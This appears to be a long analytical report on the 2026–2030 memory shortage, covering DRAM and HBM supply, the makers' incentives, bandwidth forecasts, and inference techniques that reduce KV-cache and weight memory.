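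SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Forty trillion won is less than half of the company's operating profit in the third quarter alone, which was 83.3 trillion won.

### Why the makers hesitate to build

The memory industry has a long record of gluts. Most of a factory's costs are fixed, so a maker keeps it running even when prices barely cover the electricity and materials. Makers also tend to decide to build new factories when prices are high, so the factories open together two or three years later.

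The last memory slump came in 2022 and 2023. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion in one fiscal year, and it lost $5.8 billion. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023. Samsung stopped work on its P5 factory early in 2024 and only restarted it in November 2025, when the shortage was already severe. In earlier slumps, Qimonda of Germany went bankrupt in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012, after which Micron bought Elpida.

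The surviving memory makers have less reason to expand than the twenty or so firms of the 1990s had. Memory prices react strongly to small changes in supply. As a purely illustrative figure, 1% more industry output might lower prices by 3%.

- A maker with a third of the market raises its output by 10%. The industry's output grows 3.3% and prices fall 10%. The maker sells 110% of the old volume at 90% of the old price, so its revenue falls by 1%, and it still has to pay for the factory.
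- A maker with a twentieth of the market does the same. The industry's output grows 0.5%, prices fall 1.5%, and its revenue rises by about 8%.

With three firms, each can find it best to build slowly without any agreement among them.

Long contracts change this calculation. If the large maker has sold half of its output at fixed prices, the fall in prices affects only the other half, and the same expansion raises its revenue by 4%. Micron's contracts let prices move within a range, so the effect is smaller. Still, Asianet Newsable's *Micron CEO Says ‘We Cannot Fulfill The Demand’* reports that Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, says agreements lasting into 2031 give the company the certainty it needs to plan factories.

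The deposits also help finance the factories that will supply the customers who pay them. Customers have pledged $32 billion to Micron, more than its capital spending for all of fiscal 2026. Micron returns the cash late in the contract, so the deposits work like loans.

The reported offers to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and EUV machines go further. Paying for a line moves the risk of a glut from the maker to the customer, which can persuade a cautious maker to build. But the offers do not increase the number of machines ASML can sell in the same year, so unless ASML can expand in response, a customer that pays for one mainly takes it from another buyer.

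Investors are discouraging the makers from expanding. Micron's shares fell after it reported record results at the end of September, which Asianet Newsable attributes to the company's higher spending forecast. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak because investors feared that AI spending would slow. The factories the makers are starting now will open in 2028, and TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to be falling by then.

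### Are the makers holding back on purpose?

The three makers have a motive to hold back supply, since the shortage has earned them more than any expansion could have. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the summer of 2026. An industry consultant quoted by Burch called the price rises "literally free money" because the makers had built no new factories to earn it. IDC's view that supply is "more controlled than constrained" also implies that the makers are limiting it deliberately.

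The US Justice Department found that memory makers had fixed DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002. Samsung paid a fine of $300 million and Hynix, now SK Hynix, paid $185 million, while Micron avoided a fine by cooperating. A later US lawsuit accused the three of coordinating supply cuts in 2016 and 2017. A lower court dismissed it, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022, finding that the makers' similar behaviour did not show an agreement between them.

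The makers' use of their profits also looks suspicious. SK Hynix plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, two and a half times what it is spending on capacity this year, though much of that money comes from a one-off gain on its stake in the flash maker Kioxia. Micron's board has authorized it to buy back $35 billion of its shares, and its executives keep saying they will stay "disciplined" and match their supply plans to the market.

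The makers reply that they are building as fast as they can. Tom's Hardware agrees, noting that Micron expects its shipments of DRAM and flash to grow by more than 20% in each of the next two years. Micron has doubled its capital spending and plans to double it again. It has also bought a finished factory and now plans to start shipping from it earlier than it first planned. A company trying to keep supply short would be unlikely to pay for this expansion.

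Stock levels are the best direct evidence of whether makers are holding back supply, because a maker that kept finished memory off the market would see its stock grow. Micron's total inventory rose from $8.3 billion to $8.6 billion between March and June 2026, while its quarterly revenue rose 74%. Burch reports that DRAM inventories fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. Idle machines would be another sign, and Burch describes some, but the motive was political. Korean makers stored old equipment that could have made ordinary memory, and that they would normally have sold to cheaper producers, because they feared American retaliation if it ended up with companies close to China.

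Burch suspects a buyer, OpenAI, of ordering far more memory than it needs, perhaps to keep AI models from running on people's own devices. She calculates that a 10-gigawatt Stargate needs 3 million boards, each with two Nvidia GPUs and half a wafer of memory. She gives the total as 3 million wafers, but her figures multiply to 1.5 million. With the wafer yields used in this report, each board needs about 0.8 wafers, for a total of 2.3 million. All three totals are far below the 10.8 million wafers a year that OpenAI reportedly secured.

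However, the Korean presidential adviser whom Burch quotes says the order is a target for 2029. OpenAI cannot be taking 900,000 wafers a month today, because that would be about 70% of everything Samsung and SK Hynix make. So the order may have frightened other buyers into paying more, but it does not explain where the memory went in 2026.

The charge against the makers is strongest for 2023 and 2024, when they chose to cut output and postpone factories. Those decisions largely caused the 2026 cleanroom shortage, but the makers were losing billions when they made them, and few people expected demand to grow as it did. The charge is weak for 2026 and 2027, because no decision the makers could take now would add much output before 2028.

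It could become a serious charge again after that. Micron is putting up buildings that it can equip later "in line with customer needs", according to MarketBeat's summary of Murphy's remarks. Installing machines takes less time than constructing a building, so an empty cleanroom lets Micron respond quickly if demand holds up, or leave the space empty if prices begin to fall. From 2028, the share of new cleanroom space that the three makers fill with machines will be a much better test of their intentions than what they say on earnings calls.

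## How fast will HBM output and bandwidth grow to 2030?

The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips roughly quadrupled every year from 2022 to 2025. It can't keep growing that fast, because much of the growth came from makers moving wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, which they can't do indefinitely. In the middle of the three cases below, the bandwidth produced each year rises about fivefold from 2026 to 2030, or about 50% a year.

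### Five factors

The bandwidth that makers produce in a year is a product:

bandwidth = DRAM wafers × share used for HBM × gigabytes per HBM wafer × yield × bandwidth per gigabyte

For 2026, the earlier estimates give about 20 million DRAM wafers (1.7 million a month), of which HBM takes 23%. If each HBM wafer could hold 1,050 GB before any losses and 75% of that survives production, output is 3.7 exabytes. The 1,050 GB figure was chosen to match the earlier output estimate, but it is reasonable because the density of HBM3 gives about 1,170 GB.

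Bandwidth per gigabyte is the number of times a second an accelerator can read its whole memory. It varies a lot between products, as the table shows.

| Accelerator | Bandwidth | Capacity | Full reads a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3 TB/s | 80 GB | 38 |
| Blackwell rack (GB200) | 576 TB/s | 13.4 TB | 43 |
| Blackwell Ultra rack (GB300) | 576 TB/s | 20.7 TB | 28 |
| Rubin, twelve-layer stacks | 19.2 TB/s | 288 GB | 67 |
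| Rubin, if it used eight-layer stacks | 19.2 TB/s | 192 GB | 100 |

The GB300 has taller memory stacks than the GB200 but the same bandwidth, so its ratio of bandwidth to capacity is a third lower. HBM4 then raised the ratio 2.4 times, with a factor of two from doubling the connections per stack from 1,024 to 2,048 and a factor of 1.2 from faster signalling. The gain from the wider interface comes only once, as HBM4 replaces HBM3E. If HBM4 makes up 31% of shipments in 2026, as TrendForce expects, and HBM3E can be read in full 30 times a second on average, the average for the year's output is about 41 times a second. The HBM made in 2026 would then have a total bandwidth of about 150 million TB/s.

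| Factor | 2023 to 2026 | After 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafers | Makers cut output in the 2023 slump and then slowly recovered | New factories add wafers, mostly from 2028 |
| Share used for HBM | Rose from about a tenth in 2024 to 23% | Can rise further, up to a ceiling |
| Gigabytes per HBM wafer | Probably little change, as newer processes offset larger dies | Small gains |
| Yield | Rose for HBM3E, then started lower again with HBM4 | At most about 20% more output |
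| Bandwidth per gigabyte | Fell with taller stacks, then jumped with HBM4 | Rises until HBM4 has replaced HBM3E, then more slowly |

### The 4.1-fold growth in shipped bandwidth

Epoch AI estimates that the HBM in all the AI chips shipped so far has a total bandwidth of about 70 million TB/s, and that this total has grown about 4.1 times a year since 2022, doubling about every six months. For this estimate, it multiplies the bandwidth of each type of chip by the number that Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei shipped each quarter.

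Nvidia's Hopper generation is the hardest part to estimate because Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, and the H200 has more and faster memory. Epoch AI assumes that the H200's share of shipments rose along an S-shaped curve. It simulates many such curves and gives more weight to those that match six facts from company statements and the press, including an H200 share of about 5% in the second quarter of 2024, a share of about 55% by the end of that year, and total production of about 2 million H200s.

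The published ranges are narrow, at 68 to 75 million TB/s for the total and 4.0 to 4.5 times a year for growth, but Epoch AI varied only its assumption about which version of each chip to count. The total also leaves out small chipmakers such as Groq and Cerebras, and relies on public reports for the specifications of Amazon's and Huawei's chips. It counts chips when they ship, even if they aren't installed yet, and never removes old ones.

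The 70 million TB/s is a running total, while the 150 million above is one year's production. Data on Blackwell racks support this reading. The racks sold by the end of 2025 had a combined bandwidth of about 28 million TB/s, or 40% of 70 million, and Epoch AI estimates that they provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing supply.

If yearly HBM output stayed at its 2026 level, the running total would still rise by about 60% in 2027, because another full year's chips would be added to it. Slower growth in output therefore takes time to slow growth in the bandwidth available to run models.

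The two kinds of estimate can also be checked against each other. If total bandwidth grew exactly 4.1 times in 2025, it rose by 53 million TB/s, from 17 million to 70 million. The estimated 2.2 exabytes of HBM made that year could be read in full about 35 times a second, which would give it a bandwidth of 77 million TB/s. These figures imply that about 70% of the bandwidth made in 2025 reached customers in finished chips that year. Other buyers, unsold stock and the weeks between buying HBM and shipping a chip can explain most of the rest.

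The estimates for 2024 are inconsistent. Epoch AI's trend implies that chips shipped that year added 13 million TB/s of bandwidth, but 1.3 exabytes of HBM would have provided about 50 million TB/s. Chinese stockpiling of older, slower HBM explains only part of the gap. The 1.3-exabyte estimate is probably too high, or total bandwidth at the end of 2024 was larger than the smooth trend implies. If the total was larger, growth in 2025 was already below the average of 4.1x a year.

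### Forecasts in gigabytes

Memory makers and market researchers forecast growth in bits, which leaves out the gain from faster memory. The table compares their forecasts for HBM with those for all DRAM.

| Year | HBM | All DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | High teens % (Micron, demand) |
| 2025 | Over 130% (TrendForce, demand) | Low 20s % (Micron, demand) |
| 2026 | Over 70% (TrendForce, demand) | Around 20% (Micron, shipments) |
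| 2027 | 50–60% (TrendForce, shipments) | 24% (TrendForce, supply) |
| 2028 | – | Low 20s % (Micron, supply) |

TrendForce derived its 2025 figure from estimated shipments of AI chips. Growth of over 130% means chips used less than 1 exabyte in 2024, another sign that the 1.3-exabyte estimate for that year is too high.

In its prepared remarks from December 2025, Micron said it expected the industry's DRAM shipments to rise "around 20%" in calendar 2026, and its own shipments to rise by about the same percentage. The figure includes HBM and reflects what factories could supply rather than customer demand.

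Micron's forecasts have tended to start low. It first expected DRAM demand to grow by a mid-teens percentage in 2025, according to investors' notes on one of its calls, *Q1-25 FY24 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*. It later raised that to the high teens and then to the low 20s. The 20% forecast for 2026 may also have been low, because TrendForce expects growth to slow to 24% in 2027, which implies a higher rate in 2026, according to UDN's *2027科技產業大預測／DRAM 供給緊張延續 產品開發傾向高頻寬方案*. In 2026 makers got more from existing factories by moving to newer processes sooner and changing products less often, according to TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026). But Counterpoint counted only 4% more bits in the third quarter than a year earlier. If that is right, even 20% was too optimistic.

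MegaObzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже*, citing the Business Times, expects Samsung's HBM shipments to rise from 12 billion gigabytes in 2026 to 20 billion in 2027, and SK Hynix's from 18 billion to 24 billion. The unit must be wrong, because the combined 30 billion gigabytes for 2026 would be three quarters of all the DRAM made that year. If the figures are in gigabits, the two companies would ship 3.75 exabytes in 2026 and 5.5 in 2027, a rise of 47%. Adding Micron's share would bring the industry's 2026 total to about 4.6 exabytes, a quarter more than the 3.7 estimated earlier.

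### Why HBM can outgrow other memory, and why that ends

HBM can grow by 70% while all DRAM grows by 20% because HBM is still a small part of the total. It made up 9% of DRAM bits in 2026, or 3.7 of about 40 exabytes. Makers can raise HBM output quickly by moving another few percent of their wafers from DDR5 to HBM.

If HBM output kept growing by 70% a year, it would need 35% of DRAM wafers in 2027, 53% in 2028 and 80% in 2029. In 2030, it would need more wafers than the industry makes. These figures assume that the number of DRAM wafers grows by 12% a year and that a wafer of HBM always yields the same number of gigabytes.

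HBM's share of DRAM wafers reaches a practical limit much earlier, because AI servers also need DDR5, phones and PCs can give up only so much memory, and makers have recently earned more per wafer from DDR5 than from HBM. Once that share stops rising, HBM output can grow only as fast as total wafers and gigabytes per wafer allow, which is roughly the growth rate of all DRAM.

The forecasts for 2027 already use up much of the room for HBM to take a larger share of wafers. If HBM output grows by 55% while total wafers grow by 12%, and each wafer yields 7% more good HBM, HBM's share of wafers rises from 23% to about 30%. The wafers left for ordinary memory then grow by only 2%, so almost all growth in ordinary memory output has to come from newer processes, which add about 12% a year.

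MegaObzor gives nearly the same result, with ordinary DRAM growing about 15% a year in 2027 and 2028. It expects the number of memory wafers to grow 12% a year, with about half of the new ones going to HBM. TrendForce forecasts 24% growth for all DRAM, which implies about 21% for ordinary DRAM after subtracting HBM. TrendForce must therefore expect more new wafers or larger gains from newer processes. The difference between the two forecasts affects how long the shortage lasts.

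### Three cases to 2030

The cases below start from the 2026 estimates and change each factor separately. They are illustrations based on stated assumptions, not published forecasts.

| | 2026 | Low, 2030 | Middle, 2030 | High, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafers a month | 1.7 million | 2.1 million | 2.5 million | 2.8 million |
| Share used for HBM | 23% | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| Gigabytes per HBM wafer, before losses | 1,050 | 1,140 | 1,230 | 1,430 |
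| Yield | 75% | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| **HBM output** | **3.7 EB** | **6.9 EB** | **10.5 EB** | **18.8 EB** |
| Full reads a second | 41 | 55 | 75 | 100 |
| **Bandwidth made in the year** | **150 million TB/s** | **380 million TB/s** | **790 million TB/s** | **1,900 million TB/s** |
| Growth in output, per year | – | 17% | 30% | 50% |
| Growth in bandwidth, per year | – | 26% | 51% | 88% |

**Wafer** output grows by 6%, 10% or 13% a year in the low, middle and high cases. If a big new factory makes 100,000 wafers a month, the low case needs four or five new ones by 2030, the middle case eight and the high case eleven. The three makers have nine new or newly bought factories in progress, one of which won't open until about 2030, so the middle case needs nearly all of them running at full size.

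**The share of wafers used for HBM** reaches 45% in the high case, or 1.25 million wafers a month. Samsung and SK Hynix should be able to make vias for 540,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, less than half that number. Micron would provide some of the difference, but the industry would still have to add via and stacking lines very quickly. The middle case needs about 870,000 wafers a month.

**Gigabytes per wafer** of ordinary memory grow about 12% a year with newer processes, but the rising trade ratio offsets part of that gain for HBM. In the middle case, the ratio goes from 3 to 4 by 2030, so HBM gigabytes per wafer grow only about 4% a year. The ratio reaches about 4.4 in the low case and 3.5 in the high case. Gains from new processes are shrinking, which makes the lower cases more likely.

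**Yield** has the least room, since about 90% is the practical limit for twelve-layer stacks.

**Bandwidth per gigabyte** includes HBM4's doubled interface in all three cases. If twelve-layer HBM4 replaced all HBM3E, the average would rise from 41 to 67 full reads of memory a second. Stack height and die density determine whether it ends up above or below that. Sixteen-layer HBM4E holds 64 GB and, at 3.1 TB/s, allows only 48 reads a second, while an eight-layer stack at the same speed allows 97. The low case assumes a mix of twelve-layer and sixteen-layer stacks, and the middle case assumes mostly twelve-layer stacks with some eight-layer ones. The high case requires eight-layer stacks almost everywhere, or an early HBM5 that doubles the speed of each stack.

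If customers do switch to eight layers, bandwidth will grow faster than gigabytes, though each stack will have less room for weights and caches.

The makers have already sold most of their HBM for 2027, so output that year differs little between the low, middle and high cases, at 5.2, 5.7 and 5.9 exabytes. After that, output grows by 10% a year in the low case, 23% in the middle and 47% in the high. The middle rate is close to the growth Micron expects for all DRAM, as it should be once HBM's share rises only slowly. If 2026 output was really 4.6 exabytes, every figure for output and bandwidth rises by about a quarter, but the growth rates stay the same.

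### Can inference capacity grow 3.4 times a year?

Epoch AI projects that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size will grow about 3.4 times a year to 2032. It reasons that computing power has been growing 3.4 times a year and memory bandwidth 4.1 times, and that the slower of the two limits growth in the long run. The projection holds only if bandwidth keeps growing at least 3.4 times a year.

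The next table adds the bandwidth made in each case to the 70 million TB/s shipped by the end of 2025. It assumes that 70% of each year's bandwidth reaches customers in finished chips, as in 2025.

| Total shipped by the end of | Low | Middle | High | Growth of 3.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 180 million TB/s | 180 million | 180 million | 240 million |
| 2027 | 350 million | 370 million | 400 million | 810 million |
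| 2028 | 560 million | 650 million | 810 million | 2,800 million |
| 2029 | 790 million | 1,000 million | 1,500 million | 9,400 million |
| 2030 | 1,100 million | 1,600 million | 2,900 million | 32,000 million |

By 2030, the trend is 20 times as high as the middle case and 11 times as high as the high case. Better assumptions about the starting point can't close that gap. Even at 100 reads a second, the industry would have to make about 320 exabytes of HBM in 2030 to stay on the trend, which is eight times all the DRAM it made in 2026.

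Growth could still be on the trend in 2026, but it almost certainly won't be in 2027. The total grows about 2.5 times in 2026. If output is 4.6 exabytes, the total grows 2.9 times, and if all of that output also reaches customers within the year, it grows 3.7 times. In the middle case, growth falls to 2.1 times in 2027 and about 1.5 times in 2030.

Slower bandwidth growth could soon limit even requests that are limited by compute today. In Epoch AI's model, with its corrections for real hardware and 35 tokens a second per user, compute is the limit for short prompts, but moving the data already takes about 83% as long as the arithmetic. If compute grew 3.4 times in a year and bandwidth only 2.5 times, bandwidth would become the limit within the year. Coding agents and other users with long, reused contexts have even less spare bandwidth.

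Growth in compute would probably slow too, because HBM limits the number of accelerators. Chip designers could put more arithmetic units next to the same memory, but agent workloads would leave many of them idle. Software that reads fewer bytes per token is a better solution, but Epoch AI's projection deliberately excludes such gains.

### How long will the shortage last?

Almost everyone who has published a forecast expects memory to remain in short supply through 2027. They disagree about 2028 and later, and several have something to gain from what they predict.

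| Who | Expectation | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 2027 is the worst year, and the shortage lasts to 2030 or beyond | Sells memory on multi-year contracts |
| Micron | 2027 and 2028 are tighter than 2026, with no end in sight | The same, and is about to buy back its own shares |
| Samsung | Shortage through 2028 | Sells memory |
| Omdia | HBM is short until new factories run in 2028–29, and prices fall from 2030 | Sells market research |
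| Counterpoint | No real relief in production before 2028, but prices settle around mid-2027 | Sells market research |
| TrendForce | The gap widens in 2027, and ordinary DRAM prices fall from early 2028 or late 2027 | Sells market research |
| Acer's chief executive | PC prices fall by late 2027 | Buys memory |

Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, made his forecast on the day the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Webull and EconoTimes reported Counterpoint's two forecasts, and Tom's Hardware reported Acer's.

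Expectations of a long shortage help Micron beyond the price of its next shipment. Fortune (2026) explains that investors have long given memory makers low valuations because their profits swing so much. Micron's long contracts with minimum prices are meant to change that. A customer who expects years of shortage will also accept worse terms. MarketBeat reports that contracts signed after the second quarter of 2026 have higher maximum prices than earlier ones.

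Still, Micron has limited how much it would gain if the shortage got worse. Once it has signed all the contracts it plans, about 40% of its revenue will come from agreements with fixed prices or with price caps near the mid-2026 level. Its supply forecast has also changed. In June it expected supply to improve gradually in 2028, but by the end of September it said 2028 would be tighter than 2026.

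TrendForce estimates that DRAM supply fell only 1–2% short of demand in 2026, yet it expected server DRAM contract prices to nearly quadruple that year. If so small a shortage can raise prices that much, a surplus of a few percent could lower them almost as quickly.

This makes the difference between 15% and 21% supply growth in ordinary memory important. MegaObzor puts growth in demand for ordinary DRAM at about 22% a year. If supply grows by 15% a year, it falls another 11% behind demand within two years, and many buyers will have to go without. If it grows by 21%, the gap hardly widens, and a modest cut in cloud companies' spending would be enough to turn the shortage into a surplus.

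Such a cut is possible, as TrendForce calls cloud spending the main uncertainty for 2027 and notes that some of these companies already spend more cash than they take in. Chinese memory could also help. Acer's chief executive expects it to bring down PC prices, though Scott DeBoer of Micron says Chinese makers are at least two process generations behind, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Muted Despite Blowout Quarter*. A lag of two generations would not keep CXMT out of PCs, which can use older memory, but it matters much more for HBM.

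HBM should stay scarce longer than ordinary DRAM, because spare wafers don't help without enough stacking lines. SK Hynix says customers want more than twice what it can supply. If that were true of the whole industry in 2027, buyers would want roughly 11.4 exabytes. Even if demand then stopped growing, supply would reach that amount only in 2029 in the high case, and would still fall just short of it in 2030 in the middle case.

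If customers have inflated their requests and really want one and a half times the supply, supply in the middle case catches up with demand in 2029. But demand will probably grow. Google's token use and the research group Exponential View's estimate of worldwide use have both been growing about tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI, which doesn't sell memory. Tokens are a poor measure of HBM demand because nobody knows how many come from small, cheap models. But if even a small part of that growth is in large models, the HBM shortage will end before 2029 only if buyers run out of money.

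## How much more inference can be had from the same HBM?

Operators can get more inference from the same HBM by storing and reading fewer bytes for each token. For agents with long contexts, known techniques could still raise inference per gigabyte by 1.5 to 10 times. Most of that gain would come from smaller KV caches, because developers have already compressed the weights nearly as far as they can without harming the model.

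Some techniques save capacity, some save bandwidth, and some save both.

| Technique | Saves capacity? | Saves bandwidth? | Size of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | Yes | Yes | Nearly 4 times fewer bytes of weights |
| Mixture of experts | No | Only in small batches | 64 times fewer expert weights read for one user, almost none for 300 |
| Latent attention | Yes | Yes | Cache about 3.6 times smaller than with grouped heads |
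| Compressed, shared and sparse attention | Yes | Yes | Cache up to 39 times smaller again |
| 4-bit cache instead of 16-bit | Yes | Yes | 2.6–2.8 times as many tokens held |
| Reuse of cached prompts | No, unless users share a prompt | Very little | Mostly saves arithmetic |
| Reading the server's own memory alongside HBM | Yes | About 4% | 31% more output where HBM is full |

### Fewer bits per weight

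Developers usually start from 16-bit weights. Storing each weight in 8 bits halves both the HBM it fills and the bytes the processor reads, and 4 bits roughly halves both again. Storing weights in fewer bits also makes the model less accurate.

At 8 bits, the accuracy loss is close to zero. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) describes more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion weights. Converting the models to 8-bit floating-point numbers caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and converting them to 8-bit integers reduced accuracy by 1–3%. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) also found no measurable loss from 8-bit floating point.

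At 4 bits, quality depends on whether the developer trains the model for it. Laguna's developers saw a clear drop in quality when they converted a finished model straight to NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, and needed further training to recover it. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) found a noticeable drop with most methods that skip retraining. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because small errors can build up over a long chain of thought (*ReSET*, 2026). Training seems to solve most of these problems. *ReQAT* (2026) put weights, cache and intermediate results all in 4 bits and matched or beat the accuracy of the same training at 16 bits, with up to 3.9 times the throughput.

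Below 4 bits, the losses soon become large. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8x7B averaged 72.7 across eight benchmarks at 16 bits, 70.9 at 3 bits and 58.7 at 2 bits. Giving more bits to the most important experts raised the 2-bit score only to 62.6.

There is little left to gain from storing weights at lower precision. DeepSeek's V4 models already come with 4-bit expert weights, and Epoch AI assumes 4 bits per weight for Kimi in its rack model. Going to 3 bits would save a quarter of the weight reads, but for agents with 128,000 tokens of context, cache reads take up most of the bandwidth, so the rack would gain only about 3%.

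### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model needs as much HBM as any other model with the same number of weights. All the experts have to stay in memory, Patel and Singh note, because the next token may need any of them. But up to 95% of DeepSeek-V3's weights go unused for a single token, according to Li and colleagues.

That saves bandwidth only while the batch is small. If tokens choose their experts at random, the share of experts that a decode step has to read is:

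share read = 1 − (1 − experts per token ÷ all experts) ^ users

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model released in September 2026, has 384 experts in each layer and sends each token to six of them.

| Users in the batch | Share of expert weights read per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 300 | 99% |

The experts still do only 1/64 as much arithmetic as a dense model of the same size, so with large batches the design mainly saves compute. Fast services that run small batches also save memory bandwidth.

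### Latent attention

Shrinking the KV cache saves capacity and bandwidth together, because ordinary attention rereads all of it for every token.

In the original transformer design, each attention head stores its own keys and values. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads with 128 numbers each, so every layer stores 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 numbers per token. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3 8B has eight sets, so each layer stores only 2,048 numbers per token.

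Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, goes further in three steps:

1. A learned matrix squeezes the layer's internal description of the token into a short list of numbers, called the latent.
2. The system stores only the latent, plus a few numbers that record the token's position. In DeepSeek-V3 that is 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per layer.
3. When a later token needs the keys and values, the model recovers them by multiplying the latent by other learned matrices, which are part of the weights.

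So the cache is 3.6 times smaller than with eight shared sets and 14 times smaller than in the original design. At one byte per number, the cache for 61 layers takes 35 KB per token, which matches the figure for Kimi in Epoch AI's rack model. The method requires some extra arithmetic. Patel and Singh report that quality is comparable to the original design or better.

### Compressed and sparse attention

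DeepSeek has since reduced the cache's demands on memory in other ways. The V4 models merge neighbouring tokens into one cache entry, and in some layers each new token reads only the entries that score as most relevant. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a million tokens of context, the large model's cache is 10% the size of its predecessor's, and the small model's is 7%.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a cache of 890 bytes per token, a quarter of the small V4 model's. The published settings show where that number comes from:

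- The model has 40 layers, and 38 of them draw on the full context. Only four of the 38 store a cache for it. The others reuse the cache of an earlier layer.
- Three of those four merge tokens in pairs, so each token costs 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries.
- An entry has 512 numbers at 4.5 bits (288 bytes) and a 128-number index key at about 4.25 bits (68 bytes).
- 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes.

This is 39 times less than Kimi's 35 KB. The 5,900 open agent sessions in the earlier example would need about 0.7 TB of cache instead of 26 TB.

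The saving in bandwidth is even larger. To write one token with 128,000 tokens of context, Kimi reads about 4.5 GB of cache. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scans the index keys, then reads 512 selected entries in each layer and a short window of recent tokens. Based on the published settings, this comes to about 35 MB.

The evidence on quality comes from DeepSeek, which reports only marginal losses from the 4-bit cache. The new model resolves 74% of the tasks on the DeepSWE coding benchmark, compared with 54% for V4-Flash, but it has almost twice as many weights and newer training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the smaller cache. DeepSeek warns that the model may pick the wrong entries in situations the company has not tested.

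*Jet-QSparse* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gets part of the benefit without retraining the model. The software stores the cache in 4 bits, compares each new token with all the stored keys, and reads values only from the 128-token blocks that matter most. On two Qwen models, the same HBM held 2.6 to 2.8 times as many tokens as with a 16-bit cache. With 128,000 tokens of context and eight requests at a time, decoding ran 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

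Those speeds came from reading 64 blocks. With 128 blocks, Tang and colleagues detected no loss of accuracy on five benchmarks in any of four models, but reading fewer blocks lowered accuracy for some models on some tests. Models that read very few blocks could still find single facts in a long text but were worse at combining evidence scattered through it, which a research agent often has to do.

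Many operators will gain less than these figures suggest because they already use 8-bit caches. Compared with 8 bits, the capacity gain is only 1.3 to 1.4 times. Even an 8-bit cache may reduce accuracy. In *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization*, moving the cache to 8 bits lowered accuracy under two methods from 96–97% of the 16-bit level to about 95%.

### Reusing prompts

Prefix caching saves arithmetic but does little to reduce bandwidth use, because decode still reads the reused cache. The cache also takes up capacity for as long as the operator keeps it. Caching text that many users share, such as a service's standing instructions, saves capacity because one copy can serve them all.

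Smaller caches are much faster to reuse. Loading a 128,000-token cache over the 50 GB/s storage link described earlier takes about 90 milliseconds for Kimi and about 2 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek keeps the long-range part of its caches on flash drives for at least 72 hours.

Agent software can also stop the context from growing. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers had an agent work through 3 to 27 coding tasks in a row on the same code. The agent began each task in a fresh session with only a short written summary of the earlier work, so the context stayed about the same length however long the work went on. They did this to produce training data, so it doesn't show how often a summary leaves out something the agent needs.

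### Moving data to cheaper memory

Besides idle caches, operators can move some weights out of HBM. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has lookup tables containing 196 billion numbers, but each token uses only a few rows. DeepSeek keeps the tables in the servers' ordinary memory, which saves about 196 GB of HBM per copy of the model.

Data that the processor reads at every step is harder to move out of HBM. If it is kept in the server's memory, serving software usually copies it into HBM just before it is needed, and writing each copy uses HBM bandwidth. In *BOOST*, Saxena, Ju and colleagues (2026) instead leave about one page of data in twelve in the server's memory and have the GPU read both memories at once. They tested this on Nvidia's Grace Hopper, where the link to the server's memory has about 10% of HBM's bandwidth.

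At the same batch size, token generation was 4.3% faster than with HBM alone, while the usual copying made it 6% slower. When the operator filled the extra space with more users, throughput rose 31% on average, mostly because of the added capacity. Qwen3-Next, one of the models, takes up 80 of the chip's 96 GB, so adding 9.6 GB to the remaining 16 GB gives 60% more room for caches.

These gains won't carry over fully to large racks. Saxena and colleagues estimate that the link on Nvidia's GB200 has 3% of the HBM's bandwidth. They project that throughput would almost triple if the link reached 40%. But the 900 GB/s they expect from Nvidia's next server processor is about 5% of Rubin's 19.2 TB/s. The rack in the Kimi example also runs out of bandwidth before capacity, except when it holds idle caches.

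Li and colleagues propose a more radical design, in which several GPUs share a large pool of LPDDR, the memory used in phones, through a bridge chip that nobody has built. In their simulations, each GPU needed up to 93% less memory of its own, and four GPUs did the work of eight H200s.

Prefill is a better candidate for cheaper memory because arithmetic limits its speed. In September 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that uses GDDR7. In Epoch AI's model of the Kimi rack with 8,000-token prompts, prefill takes two thirds of the arithmetic. If other chips did all the prefill, the rack could serve 2,000 users at about 1.07 million tokens a second, 1.6 times the 667,000 it manages otherwise. Agents that reuse their caches would gain almost nothing, because reading those caches already limits the rack at realistic speeds.

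All of these memory types except flash use the same scarce DRAM wafers as HBM. At a trade ratio of three, moving a gigabyte from HBM to DDR5 saves two thirds of the wafer area, but a shift to GDDR or LPDDR would worsen the memory shortage for graphics cards and phones.

### Chips that need no HBM

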